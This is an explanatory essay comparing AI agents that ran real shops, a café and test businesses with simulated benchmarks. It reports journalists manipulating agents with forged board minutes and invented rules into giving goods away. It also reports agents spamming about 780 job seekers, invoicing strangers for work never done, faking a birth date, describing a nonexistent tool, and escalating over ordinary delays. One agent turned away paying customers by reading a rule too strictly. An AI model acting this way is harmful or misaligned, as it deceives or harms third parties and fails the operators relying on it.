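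### The newspaper's machine

In late 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs lent the Wall Street Journal a machine for three weeks. The reporter Joanna Stern describes the experiment in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The machine had no sensors or locks, so payment relied on customers' honesty. Stern received the deliveries, stocked the shelves and recorded what was on them.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent before it announced a free-for-all, and another cited an invented company rule to make it stop charging altogether. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

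After a week, Anthropic brought in Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive agent. For a while the new pair refused price cuts and special requests. Then a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the minutes, everything was free again, and the business ended in bankruptcy.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals as its context window filled. That might explain why it gave in after 140 messages. But the forged minutes also gave it a false reason to drop the goal, so a better memory might not have helped. The agent also needed a way to check who had authority over the shop.

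### A café and a store

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. Its agent, Mona, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and sent instructions to human baristas over Slack. Mona set up the business well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

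It was much worse at routine ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 6,000 napkins, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to an Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

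Early reports on the café's finances conflict. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the café as a success after two weeks. That same month, the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported sales of just over $5,700 and less than $5,000 left in the budget, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. The running costs are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent about $15,000 with suppliers and made about $9,000 in sales before Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5.

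The café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue. The café had taken in roughly $200 a day in its first four weeks. Ten purchases at, say, $8 each would bring in $80, so much of the early sales probably came from customers who were curious.

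Andon Labs' store in San Francisco also opened in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that its agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Rent is $7,500 a month, so the money would last about 13 months if Luna spent nothing on wages or stock. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles stock, pricing and suppliers, while attendants greet customers and fill the shelves.

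Within two weeks of the store's opening, the agent had made staff scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a local news site's report that the store had no customers and was losing money fast. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports losses, but says the employees were satisfied.

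A low turnout at Andon Market is more informative than it would be at most new shops, because the store, which sells candles and art prints, had been on the front page of the New York Times in April.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Make Me a Million-Bench, the live test mentioned at the start, allows a fairer comparison between models because all 15 businesses had the same starting money, rules and trading days. Each agent had to think of its own business, and each had a bank account, a debit card, a payment service, web hosting, a browser and e-mail. The rules required delivery within 24 hours and banned unsolicited messages. They also banned selling anything a customer could get from a chatbot.

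Spending in the table is revenue plus losses, calculated from the results Andon Labs lists for each business and the revenue Faisal reports.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

Almost all of Fable's revenue came from two businesses, one selling energy-code reports to builders and the other selling printed funeral programmes. The funeral business took $338, nearly half of the total, but it also lost $503, the most of any of the 15 businesses. The gap between Astra and Fable is only 1.3 times its standard error, so Astra's first place could easily be due to chance.

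Astra spent just $65 per business on advertising. It also turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly, Faisal reports. Andon Labs said Astra won by calculating that doing nothing would be most profitable. It added that the conclusion came more from pessimism than from data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). The conclusion was still correct under this scoring, because an agent that spent nothing would have finished at zero, ahead of all 15 businesses.

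A short test rewards inaction because a business pays for its launch before it has customers. Suppose an agent spends $200 on a website and advertising and then earns $10 a day. After 77 hours it has earned about $32 and is $168 down, so it ranks below an agent that did nothing. It breaks even on day 20 and is $3,450 ahead after a year.

More time alone would not have made Fable profitable, because its sales brought in less than it spent to get them. It turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At that rate, its 11 sales came from about 650 clicks. If 4% of those clicks had led to purchases, Fable would have made about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, still slightly less than the $1,711 it spent. It would have needed cheaper advertising, higher prices or repeat customers. The results also leave out the cost of running the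 models, so the real losses were larger.

Another company had already seen agents stay idle. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each agent received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything in 72 hours, and almost all spent most of that time in a sleep mode they had chosen themselves. Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break. Running the seven models cost about $2,800, or $400 each, which was more than the $300 each had to trade with.

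Two of the agents took harmful actions. Grok 4.5 collected the e-mail addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages, which ruled out such tactics and may be one reason its agents relied on advertising.

### Which errors did the simulations predict?

The table compares the simulations, mainly Vending-Bench, with the real businesses.

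| Problem | In simulation | In real businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded stock | Claude 3.5 Sonnet piled up goods it never sold | The café bought 6,000 napkins |
| Running out | Claude Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty | The café ran short of bread |
| Prices set too low | GPT-4o mini sold many items for little profit | Sonnet 3.7 sold tungsten cubes below cost |
| Breakdowns | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported its daily fee to the FBI | Sonnet 3.7 claimed to be a person in a blazer |
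| Manipulative customers | Absent, though some suppliers cheat | Journalists got an entire stock for free |
| Finding customers | A formula supplies them every day | 15 businesses made 12 sales |
| Law and identity checks | Mostly absent | Agents met sign-up forms, wage laws and a ban on onion futures |
| Physical work | Software does it, without wages | Baristas, shop staff and a reporter did it |

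As the simulations predicted, the café's agent bought stock it didn't need, but the causes may differ from those in simulation. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the agent forgot past orders once they dropped out of its context window. That would explain a second order of napkins, but not an order of eggs for a kitchen without a stove. A vending simulation can't test whether an agent will order goods the business can't use, because the machine can sell any product that fits in a slot.

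There is less evidence on bargaining, which mattered so much in Vending-Bench 2. The café spent more with suppliers than it earned from sales, but it may have paid fair prices for things it didn't need. Project Vend's first phase didn't test bargaining with real wholesalers, because Andon Labs played that role.

Agents' breakdowns in real shops look like those in simulation. In one deployment described in the *Safety Report*, customers wanted refunds that only Andon Labs could pay, and its staff didn't reply for about half an hour. The chief executive agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote at length about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many useless notes and tasks. Like the simulated agent that wrote to the FBI, it met an ordinary obstacle and escalated instead of waiting, although in a real shop someone eventually replies.

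The real and simulated agents made opposite mistakes with customers. In the simulation, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused refunds to protect their balances, while the office agents of 2025 gave goods away. Andon Labs also found that almost all the apparent deception in its real shops served to please a customer. GPT-5, for example, described in detail a purchasing tool that didn't exist. The newer models may be harder to exploit, or a customer who argues back on Slack may be harder to refuse than one who sends a simulated complaint. Having the journalists try to exploit a 2026 model would help distinguish these explanations.

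Vending-Bench's most serious omission is that agents don't have to find customers, since its machines sell from the first day without advertising. Fable 5.2 turned $500 into $9,628 under those conditions, yet lost money in all five of its real businesses. *CEO-Bench*, where the company starts with no customers and more than half of the runs went bankrupt, was a better guide to these losses. Even an agent that took over an existing business struggled to find customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over a working phone app with 61 users and spent much of a day looking for a way to reach more people. It gained five users and no revenue.

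A simulation can also easily miss the obstacles created by rules written for people. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a form, calling it "a false statement about identity", while Neon twice made one up. Neon needed the least help from people and still finished last, so getting past these checks was not enough to make money. Business Arena fines agents that enter a market without official approval, but an agent only has to remember to apply and never has to prove who it is.

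Physical work adds costs and uncertainty. In the first Vending-Bench, the software that restocks the machine can report exactly what is in it. The newspaper's agent had to rely on Stern's records and its customers' honesty to know its stock. A shop with paid staff also has to earn far more than the $2 daily fee for a simulated machine.

### Shops without a comparison

No human manager ran a second café in Stockholm with the same budget, so nobody knows how much of the loss the agent caused. A human might also have lost money in the first seven months, especially on the same site. The café's switch to GPT-5.5 doesn't provide a comparison either, because the café's novelty was wearing off by then.

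Other conditions improved or worsened the results. Operators who cancelled bad orders and blocked $5 laptops made the agents look better than they were, and publicity brought in customers that an ordinary café wouldn't have had. But the office shops had unusually difficult customers. Andon Labs reports several attempts a day to trick each agent, and Anthropic had invited the journalists to test theirs. Most small shops face fewer such attempts, although a real fraudster would have more to gain than someone trying to get a free snack.

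It is also hard for outsiders to measure how much people help. When someone asked for logs separating the decisions of Andon Market's agent from people's, the agent gave a few examples instead. It wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and turns to its board when it gets stuck. With such logs for the café and the store, outsiders could count the costly mistakes people prevented and estimate what each business would have lost without human help.
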